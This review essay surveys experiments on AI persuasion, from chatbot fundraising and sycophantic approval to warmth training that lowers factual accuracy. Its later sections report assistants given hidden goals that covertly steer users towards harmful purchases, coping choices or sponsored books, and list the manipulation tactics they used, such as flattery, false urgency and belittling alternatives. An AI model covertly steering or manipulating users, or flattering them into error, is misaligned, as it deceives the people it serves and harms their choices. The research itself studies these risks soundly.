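PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online* describes research in which moral outrage helped petitions spread but did not always lead people to sign them, possibly because people who have vented their anger online feel they have done their part. Leach, a researcher quoted in the article, calls this explanation interesting but says only careful experiments could confirm it. Emotional activation differs because the model tries to arouse outrage in private and the form follows soon afterwards, which leaves people little chance to express their anger elsewhere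 first.

### Giving money to Save the Children

In the last experiment of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked by text with either a canvasser or the model Claude Opus 4.6, typically for about ten minutes, without knowing which. A control group discussed something unrelated. All participants could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

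Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 percentage points (pp) of the bonus and the model raised them by 21.3 pp. The difference was 14.7 pp (95 per cent confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1), or about 15p per person. The share of people who gave something was 6.0 pp higher after talking to the model, and those who gave also gave about 13p more on average.

Participants rated the model as more empathetic than the canvassers, but it also differed from them in what it said and how it wrote, and any of these differences could have produced the extra giving. The experiment did not vary how empathetic the model was. The model was instructed to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve, a strategy taken from the petition research.

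The other ratings show that the empathy score is weak evidence. Participants answered 14 questions about their partner, two for each of the seven separate strategies in the petition study, and the model scored higher than the canvassers on all 14. Its two largest leads were 15.0 points on helping people plan when and how to act and 12.6 points on leading them towards a commitment. Its lead on impact information, the only strategy it was told to use, was 10.3 points.

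The model may have helped people plan and commit without being told to. Alternatively, people who were persuaded may have rated their partner highly on everything, including empathy. Hackenburg and colleagues raise this second possibility, noting that the answers record how participants saw their partner and may reflect a general sense of having been persuaded. If so, a high empathy rating would be a result of persuasion rather than its cause.

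*AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* (Prada, 2026) reports on a simulated "pig-butchering" scam, a fraud in which the scammer builds a relationship with the victim before asking for money. Participants trusted the chatbot more than they trusted human scammers and were more likely to do what it asked. Trust may well have led them to comply, but if the chatbot was better at conversation, that could have increased both trust and compliance without one causing the other.

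In a follow-up they had not preregistered, the researchers offered participants a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after the donation experiment. Neither the model's conversation nor the canvassers' had a detectable effect on how much people gave this time. The model's lead over the canvassers was 1.4 pp, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0, so a small lasting advantage is possible, but not one close to the original 14.7 pp.

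### Eight personalities and one fictional charity

In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) varied emotional language while keeping the model and the cause the same. They built eight versions of Alex, a GPT-4o chatbot that raised money for an invented wildlife charity. Each version was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. The emotional versions used personal stories and expressions of grief or joy, while the rational ones used statistics and research. The researchers instructed all eight to make up realistic details and keep replies under 50 words.

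The 360 participants, from Britain and the European Union, had all given to charity before. Each chatted with one version for three minutes and then decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate. Average donations did not differ significantly among the eight versions (p = 0.07) or between the emotional and rational ones (p > 0.1). Donations were slightly higher with pessimistic versions than with optimistic ones, but the result was borderline (p = 0.05) and the effect size very small.

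The emotional and rational groups had about 180 people each. If donations had a standard deviation of €3.50, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 70 cents, or 7 per cent of the €10. That is as large as the canvassers' effect in the Save the Children experiment. Genç and colleagues planned their sample to detect medium-sized effects, so they could easily have missed a modest but useful advantage for emotional language. The experiment also had no group without an appeal, so it can't show whether any version of Alex increased giving.

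In a separate check, 193 people recognised optimism or pessimism 89 per cent of the time, but emotional or rational reasoning only 74 per cent of the time. Fewer than half identified the rational version as rational when it was also pessimistic. Statistics about dying animals can sound emotional, so the comparison between emotional and rational language was probably weaker than the researchers intended.

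The chatbot's personality had clearer effects on how people felt and what they thought of it. Pessimistic versions lowered participants' ratings of their own mood by 1.85 points. Participants also rated these versions 0.22 points less trustworthy and 0.37 points less competent. Rational versions seemed more competent than emotional ones. No version produced significantly more empathy for the animals than the others, although empathy for the cause was the strongest predictor of how much a person gave.

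These results show how inferring causes from ratings can mislead. Across individuals, each additional point of trust in the chatbot was associated with €0.97 more in donations, and each point of perceived competence with €0.92 more. If trust and competence had caused those differences, the pessimistic versions' lower scores should have reduced donations by about €0.55 per person, but those versions collected as much as the optimistic ones or slightly more. People already inclined to give may have rated the chatbot more favourably, whatever it was like.

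Genç and colleagues suggest an explanation based on negative-state relief, a disputed psychological theory that people who feel bad help others partly to feel better. They coin the term "affective dark patterns" for designs that would exploit this by lowering someone's mood to obtain a donation. The mood change in their data is well supported, but they did not test whether lower mood led to higher donations, and participants who reported a better mood actually gave more. The danger they describe is plausible, but the experiment is only weak evidence that such designs work.

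### Arousing a feeling and responding to one

Emotional appeals can move people to act about as well as several other strategies. This is little evidence about attunement, because neither emotional activation nor the emotional versions of Alex depended on what the listener already felt. None of these experiments compared a plain request with one that made the same request, using the same facts, but also acknowledged the person's state.

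Attunement might even reduce action where an emotional appeal would increase it. A tenant worn out by another rent rise may join a tenants' union because someone has understood her, but she may also accept a suggestion to leave the matter for tonight. If people sometimes give money to relieve a bad mood, a reply that comforts them first could leave them with less reason to give. An organisation that wanted signatures or donations would therefore have a motive to show understanding without offering comfort, or to present donating as a way to feel better.

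The bereaved saver, like the petition supporters, already has a motive to act. She wants to get something settled, so the assistant only has to direct that wish toward the five-year product. In the petition experiments, conversation increased action most among people who were already willing. But signing a petition is a small commitment, and Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues leave open whether their results would extend to decisions with higher stakes, such as locking away an inheritance for five years. She would probably give that more thought than a petition, unless the assistant had persuaded her that she didn't need to.

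## How feeling understood affects trust, disclosure and accuracy

The bereaved saver might think less hard about a five-year commitment if the assistant seemed to understand her. On the usual account, an attuned reply makes her feel understood, so she trusts the assistant more and tells it more about herself. The assistant can then use what she has told it to adapt its replies, and she checks its claims less. Experiments support the early steps of this account well, but the evidence for the later steps is weaker. How much people say they trust an adviser is also a poor guide to how much it influences them. Training a model to sound warm can make it wrong more often, so a user who has stopped checking its claims may miss more errors.

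### Feeling understood by a machine

The virtual-reality experiment by Gomez and colleagues tested whether attuned wording makes a machine seem empathetic. Twenty adults each had four short spoken conversations with the counsellor about questions meant to prompt moderately personal reflection. The counsellor used attuned wording in two conversations and neutral wording in the other two. In one conversation of each kind, it also copied the participant's smiles, frowns, head tilts and slouching.

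The attuned counsellor scored 51.3 on average and the neutral one 44.4 (p = 0.013) on a questionnaire about 12 traits, such as warm, supportive and caring. Copying people's movements had no detectable effect on perceived empathy. One participant wrote that the attuned counsellor had repeated specific words from the conversation, which "made me feel seen".

The attunement was less obvious to participants than these scores suggest. On three questions about how attuned the counsellor's language was, they rated the attuned version about 4 out of 7 and the neutral version 3.4. Some complained that the counsellor started talking when they had only paused to think, which sympathetic wording can't fix. Every participant also used both versions, which makes a difference in tone easier to notice than it would be for someone who used only one.

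Ayers and colleagues, cited by Gomez and colleagues, found that raters judged ChatGPT's written answers to patients' questions more empathetic than physicians' answers. Such ratings describe the wording of a reply, but only the person who asked the question can say whether the reply made them feel understood.

People rate a reply lower when they think a machine wrote it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 801 people received advice about a quarrel. Some were told that a person had written it and others that an AI system had. AI had generated all of it, and the wording did not depend on the label. People who believed the author was human rated the advice 0.64 points higher for quality on a seven-point scale. The gap was wider, at 1.09 points on a scale from 0 to 7, for moral trust, which includes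 whether the adviser seems considerate and genuine. The experiment did not test sympathetic replies in particular, so it is only indirect evidence about how the label affects feeling understood.

People can feel understood by something they know to be a machine. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly varied how strongly the model acted as if it wanted a relationship with the user. To do this they used a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to or subtracted from the lists of numbers that represent text inside the model as it writes. Adding the vector made the model joke, simulate emotion, claim to have lived experiences and express interest in the relationship, while subtracting it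 made the model cold and formal.

Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional and personal matters or British policy. The table gives the average effects over the study, in percentage points.

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking model, compared with relationship-avoiding | Emotional topics, compared with political |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
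| Comfort with sharing personal information | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Reliance on the model | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Rated helpfulness | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |
| Seeing the model as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |

The 10.3 percentage-point rise in feeling understood is good evidence that a model's manner can produce that feeling, but it probably overstates the effect of attunement alone. It comes from comparing models warmer than the default with colder ones, so a company that made an ordinary assistant friendlier would see a smaller change. Relationship-seeking also includes behaviour that doesn't respond to the user's mood, such as telling a joke or describing an invented childhood.

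### What people disclose and how a model uses it

Feeling understood does not seem to be what led people to open up. Relationship-seeking by the model raised comfort with sharing only about a quarter as much as it raised the feeling of being understood. The topic of conversation had a larger effect on disclosure than on feeling understood. The gap in comfort between people discussing emotional topics and those discussing politics grew from 4.2 percentage points in the first week to 9.3 in the fourth. People who talk about personal problems every weekday may get used to revealing them, whatever the model's tone.

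Comfort with sharing was high, averaging 68 out of 100 across all conditions, so an operator may not need attunement to learn a good deal about its users. But Gomez and colleagues did not measure whether participants who felt more comfortable sharing actually disclosed more. The participant who felt seen did report feeling encouraged to be more open.

It is less clear how much such disclosures help a model. Kirk and colleagues gave only some participants a model with access to their earlier conversations. People rated the model's memory at 84 out of 100 with access and 33 without. Yet memory did not make the model more engaging, likeable or helpful, and it moved people only 3.0 pp towards seeing the model as a friend. Even people whose model had no memory found relationship-seeking models 13.2 pp more personalised than relationship-avoiding ones. A friendly manner can therefore give people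 the impression that a model knows them even when it has no access to their earlier conversations.

These ratings of the model don't show whether private information makes its arguments more persuasive. The small effect of personalisation in the political experiments doesn't answer this question either, because that personalisation used demographic facts and stated opinions. The saver's wish to get one thing settled is more private, and the assistant learned of it without a month of conversations. Such disclosures plausibly help a persuader, but this is still an assumption.

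### Agreement, warmth and trust

Approval from a model also makes people trust it more, and users could easily mistake approval for understanding. Cheng and colleagues compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51 per cent of cases. In one example from The Decoder, a technology news site, someone asked whether it was all right to hang rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

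Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined they had written a post that the forum had condemned, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of the poster's behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. According to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the work, one version of the model was told to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other was told to treat them as the opposite.

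Approval made people more certain that they had been right, by 2.0 and 1.5 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined quarrels and by 1.0 point in the real ones. It also made them less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 points respectively. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50 per cent after an approving one. The approving replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may be part of the reason.

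The experiments had no neutral condition, so criticism may have caused part of each difference by making people more contrite. Cheng and colleagues explain that a neutral condition is hard to construct because readers often took supposedly neutral replies as approval. In the live experiment, the researchers had deliberately asked for ambiguous quarrels, so some of the participants who became surer of themselves may have been in the right.

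People preferred the model that took their side. Across the first experiment with imagined quarrels and the live experiment, their trust in its competence was 6 to 8 per cent higher, their moral trust in it was 6 to 9 per cent higher, and they were 13 per cent more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions.

The first experiment also varied tone separately from approval, which few experiments do. Each verdict came in a neutral, machine-like version and in one that sounded like a close friend, with phrases such as "I'm here for you". The friendly tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or on their willingness to make amends. However, judging by the intervals reported for approval, the experiment could have missed a shift of about 0.3 points on the seven-point scale. That equals about 5 pp on a scale from 0 to 100, more than twice the advantage of the information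 prompt in the political experiments. Tone therefore mattered much less than the verdict, but it may still have had an effect of the size usual in political persuasion. The friendly versions also offered only general warmth and did not respond to participants' feelings.

Estimates in the preprint by Cheng and colleagues suggest that a friendly tone increased moral trust in a critical reply by about 0.4 points but had no effect on trust in an approving one. Only part of this pattern remained statistically significant under the stricter correction in the published version. If the pattern holds, warmth may increase trust most when an assistant tells the user something unwelcome.

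People can be influenced by an AI even when they say they trust it less. In the experiment that varied the label, people trusted the replies less when they believed an AI had written them, but approval changed their judgements by a similar amount under both labels. The reported intervals suggest that the AI label could have reduced this 1.5-point effect by up to about half a point without the researchers detecting it. In the fundraising experiment by Genç and colleagues, people found the pessimistic chatbots less trustworthy but gave them no less money. Both results count against the idea that influence within a conversation depends on how much trust people report in a questionnaire. Trust may matter more for whether people come back, and someone who returns to an assistant every week gives it many more chances to influence them.

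### Whether people check less

None of these experiments recorded whether people checked what a model told them. The trial by Kirk and colleagues came closest by measuring reliance, which combined wanting to discuss problems with the model between sessions, acting on its advice and using its information. Relationship-seeking raised reliance by 2.7 percentage points without making people consider the model more helpful. But higher reliance doesn't show that people checked less, because they can check advice before acting on it and talk to a model more while doubting its facts.

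*Characterizing the spiral*, an article on delusions associated with chatbots, proposes that feeling understood could weaken a user's judgement regardless of what the chatbot validates. This hypothesized mechanism would explain why a sympathetic assistant might mislead people even without flattering them. The label experiment is a reason for caution, because participants' judgements depended more on what the reply approved of than on how they felt about its author.

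In *How AI sycophancy shapes learner autonomy in digitalized learning*, students who perceived their AI tutor as more sycophantic also reported regulating their own learning less, and weaker self-regulation went with greater dependence on AI. Students who saw the tutor as challenging them showed the opposite pattern. These are associations, so students who already preferred to let AI do their thinking may have used the tutor in ways that drew more agreement.

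People may also fail to check a reply because nothing alerts them to a problem. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often called the approving model "objective" or "fair", and in the preprint they did so about as often as participants who used the disapproving one. Approval had more effect on people who saw their adviser as more objective. Researchers could test whether attunement reduces checking by planting the same errors in attuned and plain replies, then recording how many people open another source before acting.

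### Training a model to be warm

Most models will explain that coughing can't stop a heart attack. A warmer one might begin, "Coughing is an interesting response when someone is experiencing a heart attack", according to the project page for *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026). The paper, published in Nature in April 2026, gives the final results of a warmth-training study first released as a preprint in 2025.

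The five models were Llama-8B, Llama-70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o. GPT-4o rewrote the 3,667 training replies, with instructions to preserve their meaning and factual accuracy. The researchers compared 50 of the rewrites with the originals. Human raters confirmed that the trained models sounded warmer.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested the original and warm versions on questions with checkable answers, covering trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4 and 35 per cent wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, including 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on trivia. The abstract reports a range of 10 to 30 points, but the average is a safer estimate of the general effect.

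The researchers also added sentences to the questions to make them more like messages from real users. Some expressed a feeling, some expressed admiration for the model, and some proposed a wrong answer, such as London for the capital of France.

| What the user's message contained | Additional errors by warm models |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 pp |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 pp |
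| Sadness | 11.9 pp |
| A false belief | 11 pp |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 pp |

Unlike sadness, anger, happiness and closeness did not significantly change the gap. The result for false beliefs shows that warm models are more sycophantic, but agreeing with users explains only part of their errors. Their error rate was about 7 percentage points higher even when the user had proposed no answer, which leaves roughly 4 points that the user's mistaken belief could account for.

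Any additional training might make a model less accurate, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models (two in the 2025 preprint) on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The error rates of these cold models, Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o, changed by anywhere from a 3 pp rise to a 13 pp fall, and they made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition. Warmth training also barely changed scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8B, the smallest model, scored lower on general knowledge. The warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 pp.

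The cold control rules out the training procedure as the main cause. But the cold style was also direct and concise, so the control doesn't show which aspect of warmth reduces accuracy. GPT-4o may also have softened some of the facts in the rewritten replies, since only 50 were checked. If it did, the models may have learned to blur corrections as well as to sound kind. All five models date from 2024, and Ibrahim and colleagues accept that commercial developers may use more sophisticated training. They suggest that one way to preserve accuracy is to train on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist might provide.

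A follow-up study of a related problem also suggests that the choice of training examples matters. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) report that warmth training makes models more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety training. Ibrahim and colleagues had found that warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates, so the result may depend on the attack or the training data. Cheung and Yang report that they reduced the vulnerability by rewriting the users' messages to be disagreeable and pairing them with warm, calming replies. If the same holds for accuracy, the errors would come from training examples in which being warm never requires contradicting anyone. Their experiments tested safety rather than factual accuracy, so they neither replicate nor refute the *Nature* results.

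An operator can also cause some of the loss of accuracy with a system prompt, without any training. Ibrahim and colleagues used a system prompt to tell three of the original models to be warm and found a similar but weaker and less consistent pattern. Error rates rose by up to 14 percentage points when users stated a false belief. Suppose the grieving saver mistakenly writes that she thinks she could take the money out early if she needed to. A warm model may be more likely than a plain one to leave this mistake uncorrected, and the mistake makes the five-year product more appealing. The assistant could therefore help sell the product even if nobody had given it that goal.

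### Four weeks of conversation

A single conversation can't show how people's responses change when they return to the same assistant day after day. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people found relationship-seeking models 11 percentage points more engaging than relationship-avoiding models in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. The feeling of being understood also declined, by an average of 1.7 points a week, and it declined faster with relationship-seeking models.

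Attachment grew over the same period. Reported sadness when conversations ended rose by 1.9 percentage points a week. It rose faster with relationship-seeking models, mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the model. At the end, 44 per cent chose to spend extra time saying goodbye. The odds of doing so were about twice those in a separate group who had used a model only once, although the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two groups.

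Daily users felt less understood as the month went on, yet became sadder to leave. This complicates the idea that people become attached to a model because they feel understood. Habit could also explain the sadness, as could the regret people often feel when a routine ends.

Kirk and colleagues classed 23 per cent of participants as showing signs of dependency because they grew sadder at the end of conversations while liking the model less. That figure means little by itself, because the researchers sorted people into four categories by whether liking and sadness rose or fell, and random changes would put about a quarter in each. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. Relationship-seeking added one person with this pattern for every 23 people exposed to it, or one for every 11 when the conversations were also emotional. The one-in-23 result is of borderline statistical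 significance by the usual two-sided standard.

People who used a relationship-seeking model for a month showed no detectable change in emotional or social health, although they felt slightly better right after talking to it. Those who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. The models were general-purpose, so the finding may not apply to systems built for therapy.

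*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also lasted four weeks. Its 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with chatbots. The four main outcomes were psychosocial and included loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use. They are relevant to whether chatbots harm or help their users, but not to whether people come to believe what a familiar chatbot tells them.

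### Persuasion by a familiar system

None of these trials tested whether a system persuades people better once they have a relationship with it. Three studies address the question indirectly, each in a different way.

*Talk2AI* (2026), the dataset behind the Italian study by Carrillo and colleagues, covers repeated conversations with the same people. But the models argued from the first conversation, before participants had any relationship with them, and no comparison group talked to an unfamiliar model in the fourth week. The simulated "pig-butchering" scam involved a relationship, but the study compared chatbots with human scammers, so it can't show how much of the compliance came from that relationship.

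The most suggestive result comes from the trial by Kirk and colleagues. After a month with a relationship-seeking model, people were 4.9 percentage points more inclined to believe that AI systems are really conscious, while a single session had no detectable effect on this belief a month later. Repeated contact thus changed people's opinion about AI, but the models had simulated emotions and claimed to have experiences, which people may have taken as evidence. The result therefore doesn't show that the same models could have changed their minds about pensions or immigration.

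*Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on companion systems, distinguishes risks that researchers have observed, such as emotional reliance among some heavy users, from risks that they infer from companies' incentives. Based on these trials, persuasion through an established bond is one of the inferred risks.

To test this directly, researchers could recruit people who had used one assistant for a month, then randomly assign them to receive a recommendation from either that assistant or an unfamiliar one. Both assistants would give the same facts in the same sympathetic words, and the researchers would record what people chose and whether they looked anything up first. Comparing attached users with everyone else would not be enough, because people who become attached may be lonelier or more trusting to begin with.

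A person's relationship with one AI assistant may make them warmer toward an unfamiliar one. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), a month-long study, people's feelings about their own AI companion strongly predicted how they felt about a generic chatbot that the researchers introduced, and from the third week their responses to the two became more alike. A saver who confides in a companion app every evening might bring some of that warmth to the assistant on a financial website she has never used. But the same result would appear if some people take to chatbots more readily than others.

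## Experiments with assistants that conceal their goal

Several research teams have written a goal into an assistant's instructions and let people ask it for advice without telling them about the goal. Many people's choices moved towards the hidden goal, and most of them didn't notice. None of these experiments compared an assistant that responded to the user's feelings with one that didn't, so they show that covert steering works but not how much sympathy contributes to it.

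### Advice on purchases and personal troubles

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people each consult a chatbot about three hypothetical decisions. Of these, 116 made financial decisions, choosing a fitness tracker, a weight-loss supplement and an online clothes shop. The other 117 decided how to handle emotional problems: insecurity about their looks, a quarrel with a close friend, and a boss who was impossible to please.

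Each problem came with four options, one designed to be the best and three to be harmful. The harmful purchases were a product that might not exist, one that cost more than the budget, and one that tied the buyer to a subscription. The harmful ways of coping were withdrawing, venting and blaming oneself. Participants rated the options, talked to one of three GPT-4o agents for at least ten turns, and rated the options again.

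The neutral agent was meant to help the user find the most suitable option. The hidden-goal agent had instructions to steer the user away from the best option and towards a particular harmful one while appearing neutral. A third agent had the same hidden goal plus a list of 11 manipulation tactics from research in psychology and related fields. All three had the user's scores on a personality questionnaire.

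The table shows how often a participant's top-rated option changed for the worse or for the better.

| Change after the conversation | Neutral agent | Hidden goal | Hidden goal plus tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial, to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial, to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional, to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional, to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

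The paper's abstract gives different figures for harmful financial shifts, 35.8 per cent with the neutral agent and 62.3 per cent with the hidden-goal agent. The table uses the figures from the results text and supplementary tables, where the possible outcomes for each agent add up to 100 per cent. The hidden goal increased harmful financial shifts under both sets of figures, by 33 percentage points according to the tables and 26.5 according to the abstract. In emotional decisions, it increased them by 29.5 percentage points.

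These gaps are too large to be due to chance, even in a small sample. They measure the harm of a bad adviser relative to a good one, because no group made the decisions without advice. That comparison is fair for the saver, who could have asked an honest assistant instead.

The harm in the "harmful" options is more debatable. The over-budget fitness tracker cost $160 against a limit of $150. The agent was meant to steer the person insecure about their looks towards distracting themselves with television, games or friends, which many people would consider sensible for an evening. A harmful shift could also be a move from one harmful option to another. The percentages are therefore better evidence that people followed the agent than that following it would have seriously harmed them.

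Participants did not risk money or friendships in this experiment, and people may be more careful when they do. Sabour and colleagues also excluded anyone who reported a physical or mental illness, to protect them. This was justified, but it means the results provide little evidence about people in distress, who may be easier to steer.

### What a list of tactics adds

Giving the agent a list of tactics did not increase harmful shifts in either type of decision. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to influence people. But with about 115 decisions per agent, the margin of error on the difference between the two manipulative agents is roughly 13 percentage points, or somewhat more after accounting for each person making three decisions. The experiment could therefore have missed a substantial effect. The simpler agent also had more than a hidden objective, since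 it was instructed to steer people subtly and appear neutral. GPT-4o had presumably learned many ways of doing this from human writing, so the list may have added little.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study by Google DeepMind, made a similar comparison. It tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented health supplements. One group read information cards that favoured one side. The other two groups talked to the model, which had a covert goal. In one of these groups, the model had instructions to use manipulative cues. In the other, it had no such instructions and was told not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation.

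Akbulut and colleagues measured separately how often the assistant used manipulative cues and whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. They looked for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, disparaging an out-group, sowing doubt about people or institutions around the user, sowing doubt about the user's perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. Another language model scored every reply in the policy conversations. It detected at least one cue in 30.3 per cent of replies when the assistant was told to use them and in 8.8 per cent when it was given only the covert goal.

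With three times as many cues, the effect was far less than three times as large. The next table shows what share of the people who began on the opposite side had switched to the favoured side by the end. These shares are calculated from the paper's counts and odds ratios.

| Subject | Information cards | Covert goal | Covert goal plus cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
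| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In policy and finance, the two groups that talked to the model did not differ significantly in this respect. In health, the instruction to use manipulative cues did make a difference. It also increased the effect in finance among people who already leaned the model's way. With the instruction, 49 per cent of them moved much further in that direction, compared with 42 per cent without it and 17 per cent with the cards. So manipulative cues can add to the effect, but in finance and policy a model with only a covert goal had most of the effect.

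The comparison with the cards is harder to interpret because no group talked to an honest assistant, so the effect of the covert goal can't be separated from the effect of having a conversation. The cards were also unusually persuasive in health, where they took the form of reviews by other users, and participants there found the model repetitive and unhelpful. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training on health topics may have made it duller to talk to.

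Effects on behaviour were smaller than effects on belief. In finance, 60 per cent of people who talked to the model when it had only a covert goal staked some of a real bonus on their chosen investments, compared with 52 per cent of those who read the cards. In the policy studies, 39 per cent of the first group and 34 per cent of the second agreed to sign a petition in line with the favoured side. Neither group that talked to the model differed significantly from the cards group in donations or in behaviour in the health studies. Outcomes in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a test in one country may not predict what happens in another.

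A covert goal can by itself lead a model to use manipulative cues. Akbulut and colleagues also had Gemini talk to a language model playing a participant. When Gemini's task was to help the simulated person decide, 1.9 per cent of its replies contained a cue. With a covert goal and no instruction to manipulate, the share rose to 22.3 per cent. The exact shares may not carry over to real users, with whom Gemini used fewer cues. A language model scored the replies, and it was 95 per cent accurate on clear examples but only 57 per cent on a set chosen to be hard.

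Counting cues is also a poor way to predict influence. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice about topics such as investing, privacy and loneliness. Some assistants had a hidden incentive, such as making a lonely user more dependent on AI, while others had a benevolent one. The researchers then applied four existing manipulation-detection methods to the conversations, but the scores did not track how far people's beliefs had moved. This test ignored the direction of the change, which the tactics could still have affected. Even so, an auditor who searched conversations only for manipulative phrases could miss much of the influence.

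### Pleasant tactics and neglected alternatives

The agent with the list of tactics mostly chose pleasant ones. In emotional decisions, 45.8 per cent of its replies tried to create good feelings about the option it was promoting, 15.3 per cent used flattery, and 5.1 per cent tried to make the user feel guilty. In financial decisions, it tried to create good feelings about the option less often (29.8 per cent) and more often diverted attention from drawbacks (23.1 per cent) or presented them as benefits (15.8 per cent).

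This preference may come from post-training, which rewards assistants for being agreeable, though Sabour and colleagues didn't test that explanation. The preference also doesn't show that pleasant tactics work better than guilt, since the agent without a list was just as effective. The DeepMind study weakly supports the idea that they do. Conversations in which the model appealed to guilt or fear tended to produce less change, while those in which it disparaged an out-group or sowed doubt about the user's surroundings tended to produce more. But a model may resort to guilt when someone is already resisting, and the resistance would then explain the poor result.

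None of these pleasant tactics requires attunement. An agent can tell a buyer how happy a fitness tracker will make her, or how knowledgeable she sounds, without knowing how she feels. The replies closest to attunement offered reassurance and supported the user's own thoughts. Sabour and colleagues put them in an "other" category, which made up 2.9 per cent of replies in emotional decisions. Their agents also had to keep every reply to one or two sentences, which left little room to both acknowledge a feeling and steer a choice. The eight cues in the DeepMind study don't include warmth, flattery or sympathy, so its counts can't show whether the model used them.

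A shopping experiment shows more clearly how a model steers people. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. The researchers randomly chose one book in five to be "sponsored". Participants used either an ordinary search page or one of five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

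| How participants chose a book | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first and described all books neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide that it was doing so | 40.7% |

Talking to a chatbot made little difference unless the chatbot had instructions to promote particular books. The five models did not differ significantly, so this ability is not limited to one company's product.

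The persuading chatbots almost always described sponsored books in glowing, emotional terms and rarely described other books that way. But this enthusiasm did not predict which conversations ended in a sponsored choice. The best predictors were, in order, caveats and warnings about the other books; flat and perfunctory descriptions of them; and recommendations tailored to the reader. The models chose their tactics in response to each conversation, so these are associations rather than measured effects. Enthusiasm may also have mattered more than the analysis suggests, because there were few conversations without it to compare.

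If the pattern holds for savings products, the assistant wouldn't need to praise the five-year account. It could warn the saver that the rate on the easy-access account might fall and say little else about it, and everything it said might be true. The condolences at the start of the reply might have no effect on her choice, or they might stop her from asking about the easy-access account. The book experiment didn't test this because none of its chatbots had a reason to comfort anyone.

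The stakes were also very low. After choosing, participants could exchange their book for one dollar, and between 61 and 70 per cent of each group did, although the average catalogue price was $7.40. People kept sponsored books about as often after persuasion as after an ordinary search, which Salvi and colleagues take as a sign of genuine conviction. The similar rates show that persuasion did not leave people with books they valued less. But most participants preferred a dollar to the book they had chosen, and a preference that weak may be much easier to change than a decision about an inheritance.

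### How few users notice

Most participants in the study by Sabour and colleagues called the manipulative agents helpful. In emotional decisions, 86.5 per cent called the agent with only a hidden goal helpful, compared with 87.2 per cent for the neutral agent and 75.6 per cent for the agent with a list of tactics. In financial decisions, the figures were 86.8, 97.5 and 78.9 per cent respectively.

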